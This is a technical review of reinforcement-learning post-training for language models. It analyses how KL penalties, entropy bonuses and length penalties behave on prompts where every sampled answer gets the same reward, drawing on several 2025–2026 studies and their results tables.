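By the time the reward went flat, the model had already moved far from its starting point, so the KL penalty did not cause the collapse. The KL term was now the only one with a gradient, and the optimiser quickly reduced the divergence to about 0.05, where it stayed, but the reward did not recover. If 0.05 is an average per token, as this software normally logs it, a 256-token answer has a total divergence of about 13, which means a typical output was still several hundred thousand times as probable under the trained model as under the original. The average can look small because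 even the original model, given a long string of random digits, will probably continue with more digits.

### Switching the penalty off on silent prompts

*An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models* (Tattersall, 2026) tested the effect of the KL penalty on silent prompts more directly. The model was again Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the task was multiplication, from two-digit by two-digit (2×2) to 5×5 problems. The model generated eight answers per problem, each update used 32 problems, and the KL coefficient was 0.01. In the baseline run, 6,952 of 11,840 prompts (58.7%) were silent. More than halfway through the run, accuracy on 4×4 and 5×5 problems fell to zero, then recovered.

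Tattersall suspected that the KL penalty on silent prompts was undoing what the model had learned. The second run set the coefficient to zero on those prompts and left it at 0.01 on the others. Silent prompts still counted towards the 32, so they simply contributed nothing. Another run adopted the *DAPO* changes, and a last one kept the KL change and also favoured problem types whose recent groups contained a mixture of right and wrong answers. All scores are on 100 problems per type, and 6×3 problems never appeared in training:

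| Problem | Before training | Baseline GRPO | No KL on silent prompts | *DAPO* changes | No KL on silent prompts, plus problem selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2×2 | 89% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 3×3 | 30% | 91% | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| 4×4 | 0% | 72% | 89% | 81% | 92% |
| 5×5 | 0% | 24% | 60% | 50% | 69% |
| 6×3 | 1% | 64% | 78% | 66% | 80% |

The rise from 24% to 60% is too large to be explained by the choice of the 100 test problems. Chance variation in training could still explain part of it, because each method was run only once. Both runs lasted 24 hours, and the improved method processed fewer prompts in that time (9,920), so extra training does not explain its lead.

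It is less clear that the penalty should be removed specifically on silent prompts. With 58.7% of prompts silent, the baseline's effective coefficient was about 0.024, and the change lowered it to 0.01. A coefficient of about 0.004 on every prompt would have given the same average balance between the task and the penalty. Without that comparison, the result may only mean that the penalty was too strong. At the average rate, a batch of 32 would almost never be completely silent, so the baseline's problem was mostly a heavier penalty rather than updates that contained only the penalty.

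The *DAPO* run had no KL penalty and also beat the baseline, but it did worse than the run that kept the penalty on informative prompts. Tattersall mainly blames dynamic sampling. On one GPU, waiting for 32 informative prompts made updates so rare that the model hardly learned, and the final version used eight. The *DAPO* run also changed the clipping and added a length penalty, so the result doesn't show which part made it do worse.

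The thesis also mentions that an early trial of a separate penalty for badly formatted answers made the start of training less stable. Tattersall gives no figures, but instability would be expected when every answer in a group is wrong. Before training, the model got every 5×5 problem wrong and formatted 34% of its answers incorrectly, so in many groups the answers would have differed in score only because of their formatting.

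### Building an advantage where the task gives none

Dropping a prompt whose answers all score the same also discards information. When the checker marks every answer in a group wrong, subtracting the group mean erases that fact. Several methods try to use it.

The most conservative approach is to make the task reward vary again. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, based on each prompt's history. If the new answers differ in correctness, the task reward guides the update as usual and no auxiliary signal is needed. The paper reports better average and majority-vote accuracy in mathematics. The method should work best on all-pass prompts, where more randomness can produce some mistakes. He et al. warn that too high a temperature makes all-fail groups more common.

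In *No Prompt Left Behind* (2025), Le and colleagues introduced RL-ZVP, which keeps the answers as they are and computes an advantage from the model's entropy at each token. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which proposes a competing method, added RL-ZVP to a GRPO pipeline for two small Qwen3.5 models. RL-ZVP raised average scores across text, image and video tests by 0.1 to 0.3 points, while the GRPO pipeline itself raised them by 1.3 to 4.5 points. That pipeline already replayed some prompts, which may have left less for RL-ZVP to add.

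Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, use the model's distance from its reference instead. In their baseline run, 58.77% of training steps were silent, and the share rose from 53.6% early on to 61.8% late in training. For each token $o_t$ they compute

$$s_t = \lambda\big(\log \pi_\theta(o_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t)\big)$$

which is positive if training has made the token more likely. On a silent prompt they multiply it by +1 if the answers are all correct and by −1 if they are all wrong. They then sort the tokens of all eight answers into ten buckets according to how far through its reasoning each answer is, measured by accumulated entropy. Within each bucket they subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation, and multiply the result by $\eta = 0.2$ to get the advantage.

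The coefficient $\lambda$ cancels, as a format reward's coefficient does in an all-fail group, but $\eta$ comes after the division, so it controls the strength. For example, four tokens from wrong answers with log-probability differences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 get advantages of 0.27, 0.09, −0.09 and −0.27.

In an all-fail group, the signal makes the tokens that training has promoted most less likely and those it has promoted least more likely, much as a KL penalty does. In an all-pass group the sign flips, and the signal pushes the policy further in the direction it has already moved. Yu and colleagues say their method implicitly penalises large departures from the reference, but that is true only of all-fail groups. Subtracting the mean also reinforces some tokens in those groups, even though the checker has rejected every answer.

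The method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 18.14% with GRPO to 22.93% for a 3B model, and from 27.11% to 30.34% for a 7B model. Only part of that gain comes from silent prompts, because the method also changes the advantages on informative ones. For the 3B model, the rule for silent prompts added 2.4 points, about half the total gain, when all the other parts of the method were present, and 1.0 point when one was missing. Yu and colleagues used a single random seed, so differences of that size are uncertain.

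These methods deliberately let an auxiliary signal take over. In EP-GRPO, unlike in an accidental takeover, the task still determines the signal's sign and the designer can still set its strength. Neither feature guarantees that the signal carries any information about the problem. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests for this by comparing a direction associated with correctness against a random one. It scores wrong answers by how well the model's internal activity aligns with the direction, and the correctness direction worked better than the random one. Entropy-based shaping worked better still, and combining it with the correctness direction worked best.

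A teacher model can supply knowledge of the task. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds a loss on a teacher's correct solutions, but only for prompts where every sampled answer fails. This loss is equivalent to giving every token of those solutions an advantage of 1. The auxiliary term takes over completely on these prompts, which is reasonable because it trains the model on solutions that the task reward would have rewarded. The method requires a teacher that can solve the problem.

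### When no answer is ever right

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studied the extreme case, in which the model never succeeds on any training prompt. The task used a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long, leading out from a centre. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct received a jumbled list of the graph's connections and had to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint, but never succeeded.

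They tried four methods:

- Dr. GRPO, with a mean-only advantage, served as the baseline.
- VinePPO scores each step of an answer by sampling continuations before and after it and comparing how often they succeed.
- Rewarding Progress does the same, but a different model, called the prover, writes the continuations.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning trains the model to get at least one of several attempts right, which should encourage variety.

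All four methods stayed at zero. Faulty code is an unlikely explanation, because they all worked on a smaller graph with three branches of three nodes, which the model could already solve about 20% of the time. VinePPO and Rewarding Progress are supposed to provide dense rewards, but they measure progress by counting successful continuations, so every step scores zero when no continuation succeeds.

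Prakash and Buvanesh then gave Rewarding Progress two better provers, which could solve the ten-branch task about 65% and 85% of the time. About half of the steps received a non-zero score with one prover, and about 60% with the other. The model being trained still never solved the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words that filled the available space. Because the task reward was zero, the provers' step scores were the only reward guiding the update.

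Prakash and Buvanesh think the provers were too unlike the model being trained. The way the method assigns credit may also have contributed. Each step's score is a change in the prover's success rate, which has the same form as a potential-based bonus. Such bonuses are safe because the changes cancel when summed to the end of the answer, but this method credits each step with only its own change, so nothing cancels. Choosing one of ten branches will usually lower the prover's chances, while repeating a word may leave them unchanged, so a model could avoid negative scores by never choosing a branch.

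Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed differently. It lowers the probability of wrong answers even when every answer is wrong, and with a KL coefficient of 0.001 the model again drifted into repetition. Starting the coefficient at 0.1 and gradually lowering it kept the answers coherent, but they were still wrong. Unlike in the multiplication study, the KL penalty on all-fail prompts helped somewhat, because it counteracted the harmful push against wrong answers and there was little learning for it to undo.

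Plain Dr. GRPO learned the ten-branch task when Prakash and Buvanesh changed the training data, mixing in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes. Very easy graphs did not help. With two-branch graphs, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, and with branches of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. But a mixture of all the sizes also succeeded, so the designer does not need to know in advance which difficulty is right. The evidence covers one artificial task and one small model, and the approach needs easier problems that the model can sometimes solve.

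In the same experiments, the prover trained only on five-branch graphs solved 65% of ten-branch problems, and the one trained on the mixture solved 85%. The hard graphs were worth keeping in the training set, although none of them gave a training signal at the start. A filter like dynamic sampling would have let them in as soon as the model began to solve some of them. But a filter applied once before training, like the one that removed 21.4% of Skywork's mathematics problems as all-fail, would have excluded them permanently.

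## Entropy bonuses, from game-playing agents to language models

Filtering out problems that a model cannot solve keeps them from distorting the update, but it does not help the model solve them. The entropy bonus, which Williams and Peng proposed in 1991, is an older attempt to help with such problems. Mnih and colleagues helped make it common in reinforcement learning with A3C, their 2016 method for training game-playing agents.

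*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) explains the reasoning behind entropy bonuses. A policy-gradient method can reinforce only the actions an agent has tried. If the agent never tries the best action, training strengthens the best one it has tried until it rarely tries anything else. A language model can similarly get stuck on answers with the right format but the wrong content. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available choices, so a bonus for entropy keeps the alternatives likely enough to be tried.

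### What the bonus does to a softmax policy

A language model gives every possible next token $a$ a score $\theta_a$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The entropy $H$ follows from those probabilities:

$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}, \qquad H = -\sum_a \pi_a \log \pi_a$$

Raising $\theta_a$ changes $\pi_a$ at the rate $\pi_a(1-\pi_a)$ and every other $\pi_b$ at the rate $-\pi_a\pi_b$. Putting these into the derivative of $H$ gives

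$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \theta_a} = -\pi_a\,(\log \pi_a + H)$$

The surprise of a token is $-\log \pi_a$, and $H$ is the average surprise. The bonus raises the score of every token more surprising than average and lowers the score of every token less surprising than average. It stops changing the scores only when all tokens are equally surprising, which makes the distribution uniform. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the entropy is then $\log 150{,}000$, or about 11.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Language models in the training runs below mostly have an entropy under 1 nat per token.

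A task reward opposes this push. Let $Q_a$ be the reward the model can expect after choosing token $a$. The task gradient on $\theta_a$ is $\pi_a(Q_a - \bar Q)$, where $\bar Q$ is the average over tokens. Adding $\lambda$ times the entropy gradient and setting the total to zero gives

$$\pi_a \propto e^{Q_a/\lambda}$$

On a silent prompt, the sampled answers give no evidence that any token is better than another. All the $Q_a$ look equal, and the solution is again the uniform distribution. When one token is better, its probability depends on how much reward the others would lose and on how many others there are. The table assumes a coefficient of 0.001 and an equal loss for every other choice:

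| Expected reward lost by any other choice | Probability of the best of 18 game actions | Probability of the best of 150,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 13% |
| 0.005 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 0 (silent) | 5.6% | 0.0007% |

At a loss of 0.01, the same bonus leaves a game-playing agent acting sensibly and a language model writing mostly gibberish. Each of the language model's wrong tokens is very unlikely, but there are 149,999 of them. Real alternatives have different losses, and training usually stops long before it reaches this equilibrium. Still, the change is abrupt. Doubling the coefficient has the same effect as halving the loss, and in the second row of the table, either one lowers the probability of the best token from nearly 100% to 13%.

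Occasional randomness also does more damage in text than in games. Game-playing agents that follow the ε-greedy rule sometimes make random moves and usually recover. A language model that picks a random token 1% of the time puts about ten random tokens into a 1,000-token answer.

Shen derives a bound on the reward that the bonus can cost. For answers of $T$ tokens, a vocabulary of $N$ and $M$ optimal answers, the bound includes the term

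$$\lambda\,(T\log N - \log M)$$

With a coefficient of 0.001, 1,000 tokens and one optimal answer, the bound is 11.9, on a task where the maximum reward is 1. For a game with 18 actions and 100 moves, it is 0.29. The bound gives only the worst case, so Shen also ran a synthetic test with 100,000 actions. The bonus improved learning when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

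### Entropy that fell, and entropy that exploded

Language-model developers have seen the bonus fail in both directions. *EEPO* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 8,500 harder problems from the MATH dataset. The entropy coefficient was 0.001, ten times the value Zeng and colleagues had suggested, yet entropy fell steeply within the first few steps. Accuracy kept rising on test problems similar to the training set, but it declined on the AMC 2023 competition.

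A larger coefficient did help there, raising the average over four mathematics benchmarks from 21.0% to 23.9%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the average over five rose from 34.7% to 35.9%. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because they are the best results across several coefficients. *EEPO* argues that a bonus flattens the distribution but leaves the same approach most likely, so training keeps reinforcing it.

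He and colleagues saw both failures when they tested five constant coefficients in continued training of their 7B mathematics model. At 0.0001, entropy kept falling towards zero. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, it eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed, sooner with larger coefficients.

The right coefficient also changed from run to run. In an earlier pair of experiments, a coefficient of 0.005 had prevented the fall in entropy better than 0.001 and led to higher test scores. When He and colleagues kept the coefficient at 0.001 and changed only the set of mathematics problems, entropy fell steadily on one set and rose steadily on the other.

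Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes five versions of a Qwen3-4B agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Without an entropy bonus, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled. With a large bonus, the agent's output became incoherent. The book gives two accounts of a smaller bonus. In one, entropy collapsed again, and in the other, it grew out of control more slowly, after a temporary peak in accuracy.

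Verma concludes that no constant coefficient can work, because the bonus pushes with a fixed strength while the pressure on entropy varies during training. Two runs are too few to establish that, but other experiments also suggest it. When Shen ran GRPO with a constant coefficient of 0.002, entropy was steady until about step 175, then fluctuated wildly as test scores levelled off.

The version that worked for Verma set the entropy coefficient to zero and used Clip-Cov, which blocks the update on the small fraction of tokens where high probability and high advantage most strongly coincide. Entropy then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64. Clip-Cov has no effect on a silent prompt because there is no task update to block.

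### Agents with one reward at the end

Sparse rewards should make the problem worse. In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied agents in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text world of simple science experiments. An episode can take more than 30 turns, and the agent receives a single reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. In their PPO run, entropy swung widely while the reward stayed flat.

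Xu and colleagues first tried a larger bonus on early turns, to encourage exploration, and a smaller one on later turns. Entropy on both early and late turns stayed almost the same as with equal weights. They attribute this to shared parameters, since the same network produces every turn and a bonus on some turns also affects the rest.

Their method, Entropy-regularized Policy Optimization (EPO), keeps a uniform bonus and adds a penalty for departing from the run's own history:

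1. Average the entropy over the tokens in each turn, the turns in each episode and the episodes in the batch. This is the bonus, $L^H$.
2. Compute $\bar H$, the mean entropy over all earlier training steps.
3. Penalise any token whose entropy is below $\kappa_l \bar H$ or above $\kappa_r \bar H$, in proportion to how far outside the range it lies. Averaging these penalties and multiplying by a weight $\alpha$ gives $L^{\text{smooth}}$.
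4. Minimise the combined loss

$$L = L^{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big(L^H - \beta_k L^{\text{smooth}}\big), \qquad \beta_k = 1 + e^{-\gamma k/k_{\text{mid}}}$$

Here $k$ is the training step, $k_{\text{mid}}$ the halfway point and $\gamma$ a decay rate. The factor $\beta_k$ starts at 2 and falls towards 1, so the smoothing is strongest at the beginning.

The table shows average success rates. The ScienceWorld agents used Qwen2.5-7B and the ALFWorld agents Qwen2.5-3B:

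| Tasks | PPO | PPO with EPO | GRPO | GRPO with EPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceWorld, familiar kinds | 38.4% | 96.8% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| ScienceWorld, new kinds | 39.1% | 96.2% | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| ALFWorld, familiar kinds | 72.3% | 73.4% | 63.3% | 75.8% |
| ALFWorld, new kinds | 70.9% | 74.3% | 63.5% | 75.4% |

The paper's headline improvement of 152% is the first PPO result, a rise from 38.4% to 96.8%. Plain GRPO had already reached 81.6% on the same tasks, so much of that gain came from fixing an unusually weak run. The 12-point gains for GRPO on ALFWorld are better evidence that the method helps when training already works reasonably well.

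EPO still acts on silent prompts because both of its entropy terms are in the loss and apply whether or not any attempt succeeded. Unlike the plain bonus, EPO can also push entropy back down, since the penalty outweighs the bonus above the upper limit as long as $\alpha\beta_k$ is greater than 1. But the limit is a multiple of the past average entropy, so a long stretch of high entropy would gradually raise it.

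### Adjusting the bonus during training

The Skywork recipe of He and colleagues replaces the fixed coefficient with a target entropy of 0.2. A running value $c$ starts at zero. After each step, the controller adds 0.005 to $c$ if entropy is below the target and subtracts 0.005 if it is above. The loss uses $c$ as its entropy coefficient only while entropy is at or below the target, and otherwise uses zero. (As printed, the rule would let $c$ go negative during a long period of high entropy. The paper elsewhere requires a non-negative coefficient, so the code presumably stops at zero.)

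A single adjustment can therefore take the coefficient from zero to 0.005, a value that made entropy explode when He and colleagues held it constant. It is tolerable here because the bonus switches off as soon as entropy passes the target. In their main 7B mathematics run, entropy generally stayed at or above 0.2 and scores on AIME 2024 rose steadily. With four updates on each batch of samples, the controller still prevented collapse and improved test scores, but entropy became unstable. He and colleagues suspect that a bonus over the whole vocabulary raises the probability of many unwanted tokens.

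While entropy is low, the controller would push the model towards more random responses to every prompt in the batch, including those where the main reward is silent. The Skywork recipe avoids this for the silent prompts only because its filter has already removed them.

Shen's method, AEnt, tries to keep the entropy bonus from favoring unwanted tokens. At each position it keeps the model's most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and computes the entropy among those alone, so the bonus doesn't directly raise the probabilities of the excluded tokens. In the main experiment AEnt excluded the bottom 33%. If that means a third of the vocabulary, about 100,000 tokens remain and the maximum entropy falls only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats, so the bonus can still favor many tokens that would produce gibberish.

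AEnt also adjusts the coefficient, which started at 0.002 in that experiment. From the third pass through the data, the coefficient rose when the clamped entropy fell below 0.15 and dropped when entropy exceeded 0.24. This adjustment seems to keep entropy from exploding. When Shen kept the clamping but fixed the coefficient, entropy exploded midway through training and the model produced longer answers with repeated reasoning, though test scores were similar.

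Average scores over six mathematics benchmarks were modestly higher with AEnt. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they were 45.0% with GRPO, 45.2% with an ordinary entropy bonus and 46.8% with AEnt. For a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they were 61.6%, 62.5% and 64.4%. Each figure comes from the checkpoint with the best average test score, which favours all three methods.

AEnt acts on silent prompts because its entropy bonus is added to the loss and does not depend on the advantage. The bonus's coefficient cannot fall below a floor, set at 0.0006 in the main experiment, so AEnt keeps pushing the model towards more random outputs on these prompts even when entropy is far too high, and the task reward does nothing to oppose it.

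Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, put the correction into the advantage. Their method, REPO, compares each token's log-probability with the average at that position:

$$L_a = \log \pi_a - \sum_b \pi_b \log \pi_b, \qquad A_{\text{REPO}} = A - \beta L_a$$

The term $-\beta L_a$ lowers the advantage of common tokens and raises that of rare ones. Its average effect on the update, over the tokens the model might sample, is exactly $\beta$ times the entropy gradient. If $\beta$ were constant, REPO would be an ordinary entropy bonus in another form and would still update the model when $A$ is zero.

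The practical version, REPO-R, sets $\beta = \zeta|A|$. Suppose $\zeta$ is 0.05 and a sampled token is rare, with $L_a = -3$. The token's advantage rises from 1 to 1.15 in a correct answer and from −1 to −0.85 in a wrong one, where it is therefore penalized less. On a silent prompt $A$ is zero, so $\beta$ and the correction are zero too. The correction also vanishes in a second version, REPO-D, because its $\beta$ is proportional to the predicted drop in entropy from the task update, which is zero when there is no update.

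A controller doubles $\zeta$ when entropy is below its level at the start of training and halves it when entropy is above that level. If $\zeta$ becomes very small, its sign flips, so the method can also reduce entropy.

This keeps the entropy term from taking over on silent prompts, but it also means that REPO-R does not directly encourage exploration where the model always fails. Entropy bonuses were originally meant to help an agent that had not yet found a good action, which is the situation on those prompts. REPO-R does preserve variety on prompts where the model sometimes succeeds.

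Petrenko and colleagues tested REPO-R, which builds on GRPO, on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy during training, while those trained with REPO-R kept theirs steady and scored higher. After training on one task, a REPO-R model also learned the other task better than a GRPO model did.

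Their best AppWorld results, however, came from a method with no entropy term that makes only one update from each batch of samples. Trained this way, Qwen3-32B solved 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones. He et al. similarly found that one update per batch, without a bonus, prevented premature collapse and brought a 7B model close to their final release's performance. Reusing samples less may remove much of the need for a bonus, though it makes training harder to run in parallel.

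### Whether silent prompts cause the instability

The instability is well documented, but no known experiment directly tests whether silent prompts cause it.

The indirect evidence shows that silent groups cannot be the whole explanation. He and colleagues ran their coefficient sweep with the Skywork filter in place, and entropy still exploded at four of the five coefficients. Conversely, *EEPO* describes no such filter, and its 3B model, which generated eight answers to each hard problem, must have produced many silent groups, yet entropy fell despite the bonus.

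Entropy can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to a bonus. In one of Petrenko and colleagues' AppWorld experiments, entropy collapsed because the software rounded probabilities too coarsely, which distorted the clipping. With more precise numbers, the same algorithm made entropy rise rapidly.

Silent prompts could still cause entropy to explode. When they make up 80% of a batch, a loss-side coefficient acts five times as strongly, and in the Skywork sweep the smallest coefficient at which entropy exploded was five times the one at which it fell. Xu and colleagues tried and failed to control early and late turns separately, which suggests that randomness learned on silent prompts would probably carry over to the others. They attribute the swings in entropy to sparse rewards combined with shared parameters, but every run in their main comparison had the same sparse reward, so the comparison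 cannot separate the effects of the two.

Finding silent prompts and unstable entropy in the same run would not show that the silent prompts caused the instability, because low entropy also produces silent groups. Verma points out that when entropy falls, the answers in a group become alike and tend to get the same reward.

A direct test would repeat Tattersall's comparison with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. It would also include a run that Tattersall left out, in which the coefficient is smaller on every prompt.

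## Length penalties on wrong answers, 2025–2026

Unlike an entropy bonus, a length penalty is usually part of the reward, where group standardisation can cancel its coefficient. If the penalty also applies to wrong answers, a group in which every answer is wrong trains the model to give shorter wrong answers.

Developers reward brevity because reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often write far more than necessary. A reward for correctness alone scores a correct 50-token solution the same as a correct 2,000-token one, and training can lengthen answers without improving them. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with plain GRPO. Its average answer on MATH-500 grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, while its accuracy stayed at 92.1%.

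Long answers can even reduce accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained models with several length penalties at varying strengths. On AIME 2024, their best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. As length grew, the most common answer to each problem was right more often, but individual answers varied more. On AIME 2025, a harder test, longer answers still scored higher for two of the three models.

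### What a wrong answer earns

Most designs add a length score $S$ to the task reward $R$:

$$\hat R = R + \lambda S$$

Li and colleagues set out the formulas of several such designs, and three from 2025 treat wrong answers quite differently. Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares an answer's length $\ell$ with the shortest and longest in its group:

$$s = 0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

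A correct answer gets $S = s$, which runs from 0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer gets $s$ or zero, whichever is lower, so it gains nothing for being short but loses up to 0.5 for being long. The range of $s$ is the same whether the shortest and longest answers differ by four tokens or four thousand.

Arora and Zanette's method applies the length score only to correct answers:

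$$S = -\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\ell - \bar\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right)$$

where $\bar\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths. A wrong answer gets zero, however long it is.

L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck, trains a model to reason for a requested number of tokens. Its basic version applies the length term $S = -|\ell - \ell_T|$ to right and wrong answers alike, where $\ell$ is the actual length and $\ell_T$ is the requested length.

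Suppose four wrong answers have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Group standardisation gives them these advantages at any ordinary coefficient:

| Length reward | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed penalty per token | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 | −1.63 |
| L1, target of 2,000 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
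| Arora and Zanette | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L1's reward at least pushes wrong answers towards a requested length. The fixed penalty has no target length at which to stop, and the midpoint in the Kimi reward falls as the group's answers get shorter.

Another design, the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), is meant to penalise length less on hard prompts. It multiplies a per-token penalty by the share of answers that are correct, or by $1/G$ if none are. With 16 answers, the penalty on an all-fail prompt is a sixteenth of the penalty on an all-pass prompt. But that factor is the same for every answer in the group, so on all-fail prompts, which were meant to get the most leniency, group standardisation removes it along with the coefficient.

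### Five runs with a small reasoning model

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, by Jungseob Lee and colleagues, contains the most direct experiment on penalising wrong answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, with 16 answers per problem. The reward was

$$r = c + 0.3\,c\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right) - \beta\,(1-c)\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right) + r_{\text{format}}$$

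Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L$ is the limit of 8,192 tokens. The format reward is 1 for a valid think block and a boxed answer. Every run had the same bonus for short correct answers, and only $\beta$, the weight on the length of wrong answers, varied. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens, including the final response:

| Step | Weight 0, first seed | Weight 0, second seed | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.10 |
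| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
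| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

All three runs with a positive length-penalty weight on wrong answers collapsed, even at 0.01, a thirtieth of the weight on correct answers. With a weight of zero, one seed remained stable and the other collapsed. Lee and colleagues conclude that length penalties on wrong answers cause a structural collapse, and that removing them is necessary but not sufficient for stability.

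The surviving run may only have been collapsing more slowly. Its answers were still getting shorter when training stopped, and its accuracy had just dropped by 3.4 points. At about 1,800 tokens, the runs with weights of 0.05 and 0.10 still scored 83.8% and 82.8%, close to the surviving run's final score at 2,255 tokens. On harder tests, the surviving run's accuracy had already fallen from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, about level with the collapsed runs, and from 30.0% to 10.0% on AIME 2025. It fell less on MATH-Hard, from 76.4% to 70.9%.

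### Checking the explanation

Lee and colleagues blame two effects of the length penalty. In groups with both right and wrong answers, it steadily favours shorter wrong ones. In groups where every answer is wrong, they argue, the advantage grows without limit as the answers' lengths converge, which produces explosive updates.

The explosive updates cannot happen, because group standardisation caps every advantage, at 3.87 with 16 answers. But standardisation also cancels the length penalty's coefficient when every answer in a group fails, so a weight of 0.01 has the same effect there as one of 0.10. That could explain why such a small weight did so much damage.

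If the small length weight on wrong answers mattered, it mattered in all-fail groups, where every answer is wrong, because its effect in mixed groups is too small. In a group of eight right and eight wrong answers, where the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.6, a difference of 4,000 tokens between two wrong answers changes the advantage by about 0.008 at a weight of 0.01. The same difference between two correct answers changes it by about 0.24. The paper puts the share of all-fail groups at 2.8% for problems the model solves 20% of the time, but they would be much more common on problems it almost never solves.

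A more basic problem is that the length term has opposite signs in the printed reward and the analysis. In the printed reward, a wrong answer loses $\beta(1-\ell/L)$, which shrinks as the answer gets longer, so longer wrong answers are favoured. At a weight of 0.10, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.088 and one of 8,000 tokens loses only 0.002. The analysis assumes a reward of $-\beta\ell$, which favours shorter wrong answers. The appendix does not resolve the conflict, because its proof assumes that the reward falls with length while its list of exact formulas repeats the version in which the reward rises.

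*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists a reward for wrong answers that rises from −10 at zero length to 0 at full length. The design as printed would make sense, since it encourages a model to keep thinking when it has not found the answer.

If the code matches the printed formula, the penalty on wrong answers worked against the collapse, and the most likely cause is the bonus for short correct answers, which all five runs shared. Among the four runs that collapsed, the one with the largest penalty weight kept its length and accuracy longest, which fits this explanation. But the only run that did not collapse had a penalty weight of zero, and with so few runs the order could be chance.

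The paper's other collapsed runs are also inconclusive. One subtracted $0.3\,\ell/L$ from every answer's reward, which penalises long wrong answers, and ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens. But a version of GRPO-LEAD gave every wrong answer a flat −1 and still fell to 55.8% with 1,005 tokens. Another run, ReCut, gave wrong answers $-1/\ell$, which favours longer ones, and fell to 65.6%. Of the six collapsed configurations that the paper classes as penalising wrong answers, only one has a printed formula that favours shorter wrong answers.

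The format reward may also have shortened answers in every run. An answer that reaches the token limit has no boxed answer and loses a full point, ten times the largest length penalty at a weight of 0.10. The untrained model averaged 8,404 tokens on the hardest MATH-500 problems when allowed 16,384, so many answers to hard training problems must have hit the limit of 8,192. In an all-fail group, the answers that finished within the limit would have received a positive advantage whatever the value of $\beta$.

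One of the paper's measurements is also hard to reconcile with explosive updates. In collapsing runs, the share of groups with no spread in reward passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell, and such groups produce no reward-driven update. A share this high is also odd with a positive weight, because any difference in reasoning length should then change the reward. In half the groups, all 16 answers would need to have the same number of reasoning tokens, possibly zero.

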